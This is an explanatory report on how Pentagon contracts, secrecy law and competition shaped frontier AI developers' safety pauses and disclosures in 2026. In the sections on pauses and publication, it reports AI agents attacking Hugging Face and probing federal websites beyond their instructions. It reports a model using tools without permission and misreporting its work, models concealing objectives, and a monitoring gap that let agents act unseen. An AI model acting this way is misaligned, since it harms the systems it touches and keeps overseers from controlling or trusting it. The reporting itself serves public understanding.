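Anthropic's refusal probably helped OpenAI get these terms. The Pentagon was losing the only frontier model on its classified networks just as the war with Iran began, which gave the next supplier unusual bargaining power. Reporters and customers had also learned from the public quarrel to look for the gap in surveillance law, so OpenAI's first wording drew immediate criticism. Officials might have given OpenAI similar terms anyway because they liked it better than Anthropic, but that wouldn't explain the March amendment, which followed the backlash.

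Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that Google's agreement two months later contained no guarantee on surveillance comparable to OpenAI's, although he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the evidence available, and was disappointed that they had drawn so much less attention. xAI has published no limits. When a customer has several interchangeable suppliers, the most permissive contract sets the practical limit. ChatGPT and Grok both run on Maven, for example, so a unit that OpenAI's clause blocks might be able to give the same job to Grok.

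The refusal's main effect was to inform the public. Without the dispute there would have been no court findings on how little Anthropic could see of Claude Gov, and OpenAI would have had much less reason to publish any contract clauses. The refusal had a mixed effect on what each side risks in a future dispute. The Pentagon spent seven months replacing Claude, which might make officials hesitate before another such fight. But the designation also made refusing riskier for every other developer, and Google could cite that risk when its own staff objected.

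The replacement argument also has a problem when every company uses it. Each new agreement raises *p* for the companies that haven't signed, until the last holdout can truthfully say that its refusal would make no difference. The February letter made this point about the Pentagon's tactics, which it said work only "if none of us know where the others stand." The remedy would be for several developers to refuse together, but competitors that agree not to sell to a customer may be breaking antitrust law. The argument therefore fairly describes the choice facing one company, but it is a poor reason to think that the industry as a whole couldn't have avoided the terms it accepted.

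### Supplying the military in order to influence it

Some people go further than the replacement argument and say that a careful developer should want defense work because its engineers can show analysts where the model makes mistakes, notice bad practices early and be present when officials write policy. A company that stays out leaves these opportunities to firms that may not care.

Anthropic's first two years on classified networks are good evidence for this view. Claude was initially the only frontier model on those networks, and the Pentagon at the time accepted Anthropic's red lines on its use. If Anthropic had stayed away in 2024, the first supplier would probably have been a company that set fewer conditions, and the red lines might never have appeared in a Pentagon contract.

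The evidence that developers have influence after delivery is much weaker. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, so it couldn't influence uses it didn't know about. The one question an executive is known to have asked about an operation was held against the company. In June 2026 Amodei told an interviewer that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International attributed to the United States. He added that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

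Anthropic's terms also mostly loosened while it worked with the military, from allowing a few exceptions in 2024 to keeping only two prohibitions in 2026. Some of that may be because Anthropic learned that many military tasks are harmless and came to trust the Pentagon. Still, if working closely with the military gave a developer much influence, the Pentagon should have made some concessions too, and the public record contains none that lasted.

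A careful supplier's influence seems to come from the terms it can write into a contract while it is hard to replace, and that influence shrinks once the military has alternatives. If OpenAI's cleared staff ever got the military to drop a harmful use, that would be the best evidence yet that a supplier can restrain the military from the inside, but secrecy rules might keep them from disclosing it.

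## Judging whether defense ties make developers less willing to slow down

Refusing a military use puts one customer's business at risk, whereas slowing down delays what a developer sells to everyone, and the Pentagon is only one of many customers who may object. Slowing down can mean postponing training on a new model, withholding a finished model from the public, or withdrawing a model that customers already use. Defense ties matter least for a pause in training, because models already running on classified networks keep working.

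### How a defense customer could discourage a pause

The known delivery terms put little pressure on developers to keep going, although delivery duties seem like the most direct source of such pressure. Hegseth's January memorandum calls for new models to reach the military within 30 days of public release, so the deadline doesn't apply to a model that a developer holds back. The clauses OpenAI has published cover how the Pentagon may use its models and set no delivery dates, but most of the contract text for these deals is still secret.

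The pressure is stronger once agencies rely on a model, because Trump's June memorandum requires the government's approval for any material change. If a developer found that a model it had delivered was hiding mistakes from its users, it would need officials' approval to replace the copy on their network. They might agree at once, but in the middle of a war they might want to keep the old model.

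A developer also has to consider how officials will interpret a delay. An administration that sees AI as a race with China can treat a voluntary pause as helping China, and it also grants export permission and opens investigations. Rivals can also take over a developer's defense work quickly. ChatGPT and Grok took over Claude's work on Maven within months, and once analysts have rewritten their prompts for a new model, the old supplier has to win them back.

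### How it could make a pause easier

Defense work could also help a company slow down, for example by providing steady income, but that income is too small to make a difference for the biggest developers. Anthropic's purchases and leases for the coming year come to about $190 million a day, so a Pentagon contract worth $100 million a year would cover roughly half a day. A startup that earns a quarter of its sales from the Pentagon is better placed to wait, provided the contract pays for the model it has already delivered and doesn't depend on the next one.

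Government backing could make it easier for rival developers to slow down together. Such coordination may break antitrust law, but the government might protect the companies through the Defense Production Act's provision for supervised cooperation. There is no public sign that officials have offered AI developers this protection for a slowdown.

A company that has promised to pause until its security is good enough may need the state's help to start again. Anthropic (2026), explaining a change to its safety rules, cited a report on protecting model weights by the research organization RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from "the national security community." That help, including shared intelligence about threats, would make a pause shorter or unnecessary. It would make the company more willing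 to pause only if a warning from, say, the NSA persuaded it that somebody was about to steal the weights.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

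Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the promise, took effect on February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and it issues a risk report every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances.

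Anthropic's stated reasons don't involve the Pentagon. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. By the time laboratory trials ended, stronger models were available. Federal action on safety had also stalled, and Anthropic thought one company might be unable to build the safeguards that later models would need. Holden Karnofsky, one of the policy's originators, gave a less flattering reason. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, he wrote that the old commitments created pressure to understate what models could do in internal risk assessments.

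Most of these explanations involve competition. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that a company that stopped while others went on would have no credibility to talk about risks. This is the replacement argument applied to a whole model instead of a single military use, and it has the same weakness when every company uses it.

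The evidence that the Pentagon dispute caused the change is weak. The dates coincide, and in the same week the Pentagon agreed to let xAI's Grok into classified systems, so Anthropic could see that it would have a competitor there. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate," which the administration had helped to create. But that complaint was about the government's unwillingness to regulate, and a developer with no defense contracts would have faced the same climate.

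The evidence against a link is stronger. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reports that an unnamed source said the timing had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute, though an anonymous denial counts for little by itself. Anthropic released the new policy with a safety roadmap and a first risk report, which would have taken more than a day to write, so that day's ultimatum can't have prompted them. The longer dispute, which began in the fall, could have. But the Pentagon was asking for a different concession, that Anthropic give up its red lines, and Anthropic publicly refused two days later. If Anthropic had been trying to please Hegseth, it would have given those up first.

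Anthropic did not restore the commitment after losing the Pentagon's business. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May, and in August Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) still described the commitment as rolled back.

The old promise may have been weaker than it looked. Commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that the policy had never made clear when Anthropic would stop, and that the decision ultimately depended on whether the company's leaders thought a pause was a good idea.

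Transformer reports that Anthropic will still hold itself to its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. But a substantial lead would also leave agencies without a substitute, as Mythos did in the spring. Anthropic would therefore have to wait when officials had the most reason to press it to go ahead.

### OpenAI's pauses and its government customers

OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, even though it had more defense business than ever before. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped for two weeks, on the latest models it meant to release, reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It disclosed this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and said its largest planned training run was still on hold.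 It restarted that run on August 28.

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this contrast a "script flip," because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded, carried on while OpenAI, a Pentagon supplier, was pausing.

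Neither that post nor *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's September 1 update, mentioned an exemption for government customers. OpenAI didn't need one, because the pause covered training and some internal research, and customers could keep using the models they had. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil at about the time the big run restarted. There is no public sign that the Pentagon complained about the pause or lost anything because of it.

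When OpenAI did restrict access, the US government got more than most customers. The company judged that Astra, its next flagship model, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It delayed the release by a few weeks and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access program, though OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

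The clearest way a defense tie may make caution easier is by giving agencies a model before the public gets it. Officials who already have the model have little reason to object to the public's wait. Because the delay hurts the agencies less than it hurts other users, their acceptance of it is weak evidence that they would accept a delay in their own access.

On September 25 OpenAI paused training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information, and the Education Department said it found no impact on its website or databases. Neither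 agency took a position on the pause in these statements.

Training resumed on October 1, six days later, but OpenAI disclosed this only on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the meantime it had set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. A day before the disclosure, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

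OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, says the model was better than earlier ones at doing complex tasks without human help, but it sometimes used outside tools without permission and didn't always report honestly what it had done. OpenAI said the training pause hadn't affected this model, and it plans to build later versions from the same base.

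A defense customer has no obvious reason to want a model that misreports its own work. If an officer asks for a summary of 500 intercepted messages, and the model reads 50 and claims to have read them all, she is worse off than with the older version. Michael had complained in March that Anthropic might change Claude's behavior in the middle of an operation, and misreporting poses a similar danger. Shelving the model therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would withhold one that a military customer badly wanted.

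OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Axios listed the departures of its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. The company was also preparing to go public. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, a Republican, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

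### The calls for a slower pace and the president's answer

Axios reported that by August the frontier companies had joined in signing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." "Pacing" was a milder word than "pausing," and it left each company to decide how much to slow down. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because the company has to. In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," which called for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's leaders also called for a slowdown.

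Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters in late September that the United States is not going to be "putting on brakes" and that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." Days earlier he had agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, so he accepts that some exist, though he thinks people exaggerate them.

There is a serious argument for the president's position. A voluntary pause would bind only the companies that chose it, so Chinese developers could carry on. It would also delay the agencies that defend American networks in getting the best tools for finding software flaws. But the argument is weaker if the American lead is as large as Trump says, because a delay of a few weeks would use up little of it. His best reply is that American developers gained that lead because they did not stop.

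The Trump administration hasn't always favored speed. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models, and by August it was building a process for evaluating models before release. Companies still didn't know how long a review would take or what the government hoped to learn from it. Trump objects to a general slowdown, but his officials have kept ways to hold back individual models.

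Executives don't seem to have lost access by asking for a slower pace. Mother Jones listed Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the guests due to have lunch with Trump on September 29, although the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic.

On November 30 Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no safety incident had prompted the decision. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter wait to competition and to investors who want new models quickly.

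The delay was still running in early December, and Anthropic says it will extend it if safety work isn't far enough along by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments are continuing and will recover some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and monitoring. Amodei also asked Congress for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, and for a regulator that could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Altman and Brockman replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become.

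Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion from its listing, so it could more easily afford to wait. But its shares had fallen below the offering price the week before, which made it harder to ignore investors. The Pentagon's business was too small to matter much by comparison.

### What six decisions by two companies can show

**Decisions about slowing down in 2026**

| Decision | Defense stake at the time | Direction | Rival explanations |
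|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February 24) | Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, in dispute | Less willing to pause | Competition, no federal regulation, unclear thresholds |
| Anthropic says it needs no pause (August 14) | Excluded by the Pentagon | Carried on | Confidence in its safeguards, coming share sale |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest run until August 28 | Classified agreement; joining GenAI.mil | Slower | Hugging Face attack, staff departures, planned share sale |
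| OpenAI pauses training again (September 25 to October 1) | Same | Slower, briefly | New incidents, lawsuits, press coverage |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | Same | Slower | The model was unreliable for any customer |
| Anthropic delays its next model (announced November 30) | Excluded by the Pentagon; other government business | Slower | Amodei's public promises, staff concern, cash from the listing |

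Pentagon suppliers slowed down in three of their four decisions, and the excluded company slowed down in one of its two. These counts are far too small to show that defense ties make developers more cautious. OpenAI's decisions all came within a few months of the Hugging Face attack, so they are closer to one case than three. Anthropic's defense stake changed in March, but so did much else, including the capability of its models and the size of its business.

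The public record is also skewed. A company that decided against a pause because the military wanted its next model would have no reason to announce it, so the known cases are mostly ones in which the military had little to lose. The pauses were short, with the longest planned at six weeks by Anthropic, and none took away a model that soldiers or analysts were already using. A contract clause with a delivery date for an untrained model, or an official's email pressing for a release to go ahead, would be better evidence than all six decisions.

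## Judging whether secrecy and defense ties limit what developers publish

Outsiders learn about most incidents, pauses and dangerous abilities only when a developer describes them. Defense work could reduce what developers disclose, either because the law forbids a company to publish something it learned on a classified network or because the company keeps quiet to avoid annoying officials who can hurt it. The legal limits are written down, but self-censorship is much harder to observe because a company is unlikely to announce that it withheld a report.

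### How a safety finding becomes unpublishable

A developer's engineers might use commercial satellite photographs to discover that a model invents map coordinates when the ground is snowy. They can publish this because Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it.

But if an intelligence analyst discovers the flaw using classified photographs and tells an engineer with a clearance, the finding is probably classified, because it could reveal what the agency photographs or how it uses the model. The company can repeat the test with commercial photographs and publish that result, but the engineer still can't confirm that the classified incident happened or explain why the company thought to test snow.

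People with security clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life, and some also agree to let officials review their writing before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without submitting it for review as he had promised. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

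Contracts can restrict the release of unclassified information too. The Pentagon's security rules require a cleared contractor to get approval before releasing unclassified information about a classified contract. A standard defense clause sets a similar rule for other contracts, with exceptions for information that is already public and for some basic research. The 2025 contracts with frontier developers were prototype agreements, to which most standard clauses don't apply, so their publication rules depend on what each company negotiated.

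The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats data on designing and making nuclear weapons as secret unless the government has declassified it, even if a private company produced the data with no government help. A developer that asks its model for a bomb design and gets a correct answer may therefore have created secret data on its own computers. It can't safely publish the transcript, and it may need scientists with security clearances to check the answer.

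The constitutional limits of that rule are unsettled. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled.

Patent law can also keep private work secret. If a developer applies for a patent on a way to detect hidden instructions in a model, the patent office can show the application to defense agencies and, at their request, order the company to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. It covers only what is in the application, and safety researchers rarely need a patent, so secrecy orders probably block the publication of few safety findings.

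**Who can keep a finding secret, and how to object**

| Route | Who decides | How a developer or employee can object |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Officials with classification authority | Someone authorized to hold the information can challenge its classification inside the government |
| Duties that come with a clearance | The agency that reviews the manuscript | Appeal within the agency, then sue |
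| Atomic Energy Act | The Energy Department and prosecutors | Ask for declassification, or fight an injunction or a prosecution |
| Invention secrecy order | The patent office, at a defense agency's request | Appeal to the commerce secretary; claim compensation |
| Contract clause | The agency's contracting officer | Negotiate before signing, or bring a contract claim |

### Why courts rarely review a lost clearance

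A developer that follows all these rules can still worry that it will lose its clearance over an embarrassing report. In the leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (Blackmun, 1988), Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a submarine refit base after the Navy denied him a clearance. The question was whether the board that hears federal employees' appeals could decide if the denial was justified.

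In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an outside body could not review the merits of a security clearance decision, reasoning that it lacked the expertise to do so. Judges usually presume that people can appeal an agency's decision, but that presumption "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security," the Court wrote in a passage quoted by Fed Circuit Blog. A clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do, so officials need not wait for a leak before denying clearance.

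In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a Law Library of Congress study, Fisher (2009) argues that *Egan* was originally about what Congress meant in one statute, and that officials now cite it to claim almost unchecked power over secrets. His reading matters most when someone says that officials revoked a clearance to punish speech. The Supreme Court seemed to leave room for such cases later in 1988, when it let a fired CIA employee bring constitutional claims in *Webster v. Doe*.

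The D.C. Circuit left little room to challenge clearance decisions in court in *Lee v. Garland*. The FBI had revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, and he said the real reasons were his race, national origin and protected speech. Katsas (2024) wrote for a unanimous panel that *Egan* bars judges from hearing those claims, including the constitutional ones. *Clear Statements on Clearances*, published by Notice & Comment, says the court did not apply *Webster* because that case concerned an agency head's legal power to fire staff. Katsas also wrote the September ruling against Anthropic. Judge Henderson dissented in Anthropic's favor but was on the unanimous *Lee* panel, so a developer can't assume that a judge skeptical of an exclusion will also review a clearance decision.

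The government reads the rule very broadly. When President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, Judge Amir Ali found that the administration had acted in "retribution," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*. The government appealed, and in May 2026 its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that courts can't review a revocation even if the president acted because of race or because someone refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*.

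These cases concern individuals, but a company's facility clearance rests on the same kind of prediction, and judges would probably defer similarly. A developer that lost its clearance after publishing something would therefore be in a worse legal position than Anthropic was after its exclusion. Two courts examined the reasons for that exclusion, and one ruled for the company.

A developer that lost its facility clearance couldn't take on new classified work. Its employees' clearances would normally lapse, because they depend on working for a cleared employer. A model already running on a classified network might stay there, since the customer has the copy, but nobody at the company could be told about its mistakes. Losing the clearance wouldn't free anyone to discuss past classified work.

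The financial loss would be small for Anthropic but much larger for SpaceX, which would have to consider its military launch business before xAI published anything that might endanger a clearance.

### What developers publish about government variants

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing what the model can do, how it failed in tests and what safeguards it has. Claude Gov has no known public system card. When Anthropic announced the Claude Gov models in 2025, it said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models and refused less often when handling classified material. It published no results that would let readers compare the two groups.

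The commercial model's card is a poor substitute for one on Claude Gov, which is trained differently and has no filter that can block a request. A refusal rate measured on commercial Claude may therefore be too high for the version analysts use. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each version but haven't published their results. The cloud providers are outside the government, but they earn money from hosting the model. No independent evaluator is known to have tested Claude Gov and published the results.

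It is less clear what information is missing for OpenAI and Google. If an agency uses the same weights as the public, the public system card describes the model fairly well, although it may not cover the agency's filters. If the company has retrained the model to refuse less, readers need separate results for that version. Whether it has done so is more than a technical question for OpenAI, because its contract includes a disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates".

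The Pentagon has a good reason to withhold some of these results, such as prompts that make a targeting assistant fail, because they would help an enemy. But a summary comparing how often the government and commercial versions refuse requests to track Americans would help an enemy very little.

### Joint testing that did reach the public

Some work with security agencies has produced useful publications. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, built a filter that tries to separate dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about reactors or medicine. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used it to write test conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic published the method and reported about 96 percent accuracy in early tests. The list stayed private, as did the results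 of the agency's earlier classified tests of Claude's nuclear knowledge.

This division was sensible because other developers could copy the approach without learning which words to avoid. But an accuracy figure from the company that built the filter is weaker evidence than one from an outside tester.

The partnership was also vulnerable to the Pentagon dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that after Trump's order in February 2026, the nuclear agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether the orders affected the filter, but they show that a disagreement over one agency's contract can interrupt other agencies' work with the same developer.

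Government testing institutes have published more. In August 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint report on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In it, American testers reported getting around most of the built-in safeguards they tried. Anthropic was already supplying models for classified networks, but the institutes still published the unflattering result.

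The institutes don't publish everything. In May 2024 the British institute reported results for five models but replaced their names with colors, so a customer couldn't tell which model had failed. CAISI found two serious security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The public learned of them from OpenAI in September 2025, after the company had fixed them.

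Neither institute has published the detailed terms that decide what its staff may say about a particular model. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer unhappy with a report can give testers less access next time. CAISI had more freedom when it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because anyone can download their weights and CAISI didn't need the company to grant access. It also had a political reason to be critical, since American officials like to show that Chinese models are worse. Testers are therefore likely to be bluntest in public about the companies whose cooperation they need least.

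### A delay that no secrecy law explains

In August 2026 OpenAI learned of a breach of an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reported the breach to Australia on September 10, between 10 and 40 days after learning of it.

OpenAI was a Pentagon supplier at the time, but there is no public sign that defense work or a secrecy rule caused the delay. A company may delay a report because it needs time to find out what happened and an early account could be wrong, or because it wants to avoid bad publicity or lawsuits. A developer with no government customers would have the same reasons. The case is mainly a warning against blaming every silence on the national-security state.

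It also shows that withholding information from the public and withholding it from the victim need separate justifications. Publishing details of an open security hole could help other attackers, but a private call to the Australian government would not, and it could have let officials check their own records sooner.

### Evidence that people are afraid to speak

The best-known evidence of fear comes from staff at Anthropic's competitors. On March 9, 37 people at Google and OpenAI signed a brief supporting Anthropic in California, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. The version that Judge Lin later cited had 38 signers. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The signers argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation"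 among people who understand how the technology could cause catastrophic harm.

Judge Lin accepted that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, but the government didn't dispute this, so nobody tested it with witnesses. The legal standard also depends on how an ordinary person would react, so a court can find it met without identifying anyone who stayed silent.

The brief is better evidence that AI developers' employees are concerned than that they are staying silent. Its signers publicly criticized the Pentagon while their employers were selling to it, so they are a poor guide to how many others were too afraid to sign. They also signed in a personal capacity, and the brief came from lawyers at Protect Democracy, which campaigns against the Pentagon's action (*Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach*, 2026). The signers may still be right, but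 they were making a prediction in a lawsuit.

In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) wrote that signing might harm his career, though he didn't expect it to matter much. His account suggests that a well-known researcher with other job offers can speak out without much risk, but it is weak evidence about a junior engineer whose job requires a clearance.

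The trade associations' evidence is less directly relevant to the question. TechNet and three other groups told the D.C. Circuit that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Most of their brief is about contracts, deadlines and the cost of removing Claude, and its section on free speech is less than two pages of 35. It contains no example of a member withholding a safety finding. Companies that decide government work is too risky may sell less to agencies without publishing less.

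The list of Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit may be better evidence. The court's opinion names employees, trade groups, retired officers, former judges and Catholic theologians, but no rival frontier developer filed in its own name. Irpan notes that Microsoft filed in its own name in the California case. Fear of the Pentagon could explain the rivals' absence, but so could competition, since OpenAI and Google gained business when Anthropic lost it.

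In the September ruling, the majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its views, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" should therefore be able to publish whatever safety research it likes. But the judges also relied on Claude's trained refusals, and a detailed system card makes such facts easy to find. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to write less about how its models refuse, although there is no public evidence that any developer has done so.

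### What defense suppliers published anyway

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the strongest evidence that defense ties have not silenced developers in general. After it agreed to put its models on classified networks, it published reports on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, explained two training pauses and disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The last disclosure embarrassed OpenAI in front of the government it was selling to. METR and Redwood Research also published the weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

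Anthropic had already lost the Pentagon's business when it published its August risk report and told investors that its models sometimes conceal their objectives, so it had less to lose there. But both companies also faced customers, investors and regulators who would have punished a cover-up, and those pressures may outweigh any the Pentagon could apply.

None of these reports describes a failure on a classified network. Some such failures have very likely occurred, because models make mistakes everywhere else and analysts have used them on these networks since 2024. The lack of reports is more likely due to secrecy, or to developers never hearing about the mistakes, than to perfect performance. Defense ties don't seem to have stopped developers from publishing what happens on their own computers, but they probably keep the public from learning how the same models fail in military use.

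### How an outsider can tell justified secrecy from concealment

Secrecy is easiest to justify for details that would help someone repeat an attack or build a weapon. The date of an incident, the number of people affected and whether a fix has been tested usually don't help an attacker, so a company that withholds them needs another reason.

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. But officials may be judging mistakes made by their own office, and outsiders can't see what they have hidden.

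**Applying the distinction to known cases**

| What stayed private | Would publishing it help an attacker? | Likely judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The nuclear agency's list of warning signs | Yes, it would show people how to avoid the filter | Justified |
| The ChatGPT Agent flaws, until OpenAI fixed them | Yes, while the flaws were open | Justified for a short time |
| The Medicare breach, from August to September 10 | Perhaps, if published; not if OpenAI told Australia privately | Hard to justify toward Australia |
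| OpenAI's return to training on October 1, until October 23 | Probably not | Weakly justified; the company may have wanted to finish its fixes first |
| Claude Gov's overall refusal rates and test scores | Very little, if the prompts stay private | Weakly justified |

Secrecy about a software flaw should end soon after the fix, so a company that stays silent for months afterward is probably protecting its reputation. Readers can also check whether anyone independent has seen the full account. METR and Redwood had enough access to contradict OpenAI in public, which makes OpenAI's own reports more believable. A statement that "appropriate partners" have reviewed an incident is much weaker evidence if those partners can't share their conclusions.

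These clues mostly fail for classified work, where outsiders may not know that an incident happened. People who do know have some lawful ways to report it. A cleared employee can complain to an agency's inspector general, and federal law sets out a procedure for bringing urgent intelligence matters to the congressional intelligence committees. A developer can also tell the agency that uses its model. So even if secrecy stops a company from warning the public about a dangerous fault, it is a poor reason to tell nobody.

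## Working through a crisis over a dangerous model

A developer's warning about a dangerous model is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The law gives developers and officials very different powers, and the ones that matter depend on which side wants to stop.

### The developer wants a model withdrawn and the government doesn't

Suppose a developer has delivered a model that translates intercepted messages on a classified network. Months later, the developer's engineers discover that the model begins to invent about one translation in 200 after several hours of continuous work. An office that gives it 4,000 messages a day might be reading 20 invented translations a day, with nothing to mark them as false.

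A developer that gives an agency a copy of its model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, probably can't access that copy to fix it or shut it down. Only the agency can switch it off, and that decision belongs to the office that runs the system, the chief information officer who approved it and, above them, the defense secretary. The developer can warn them in writing, offer a corrected version for testing, and refuse to supply anything else until they act.

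The developer could also end the contract, but the agency might keep using the model. A private customer that kept running software after losing its license would risk an injunction. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, however, the owner of a patent or copyright can sue the federal government only for compensation. Contract claims against the government also normally result in money damages. The developer could therefore win damages while the agency kept using a model that made up translations.

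A developer that hosts its own model could switch it off, and officials would then have to decide whether to threaten to exclude the developer or try to compel it to supply the model. But under Trump's June memorandum, few developers are likely to win a contract that lets them switch the model off.

The government may have good reasons to keep using the model. Armies often use equipment with known faults, and in a war an officer may prefer a translator that is wrong once in 200 messages to no translator. She can restart the model every two hours and have a linguist check any message that might lead to a strike. But she can take these precautions only if the warning reaches her, and a warning sent to a contracting office may not reach her.

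The developer also has a financial reason to put the warning in writing. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter crash, the Supreme Court set out the government-contractor defense. A supplier can escape liability for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A developer that hid the invented translations would lose this defense. Even if it reported them, it would still have to show that officials had approved reasonably precise specifications, which is hard if they bought a general model and tested a sample of its answers.

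Indemnity would protect the developer better. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the government promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks," including claims by injured outsiders. The head of the department has to approve the promise, which normally excludes willful misconduct by the company's senior managers. No frontier developer is publicly known to have such a promise. Indemnity would also give a company less reason to press for a faulty model's withdrawal, because the government would cover its losses from an accident.

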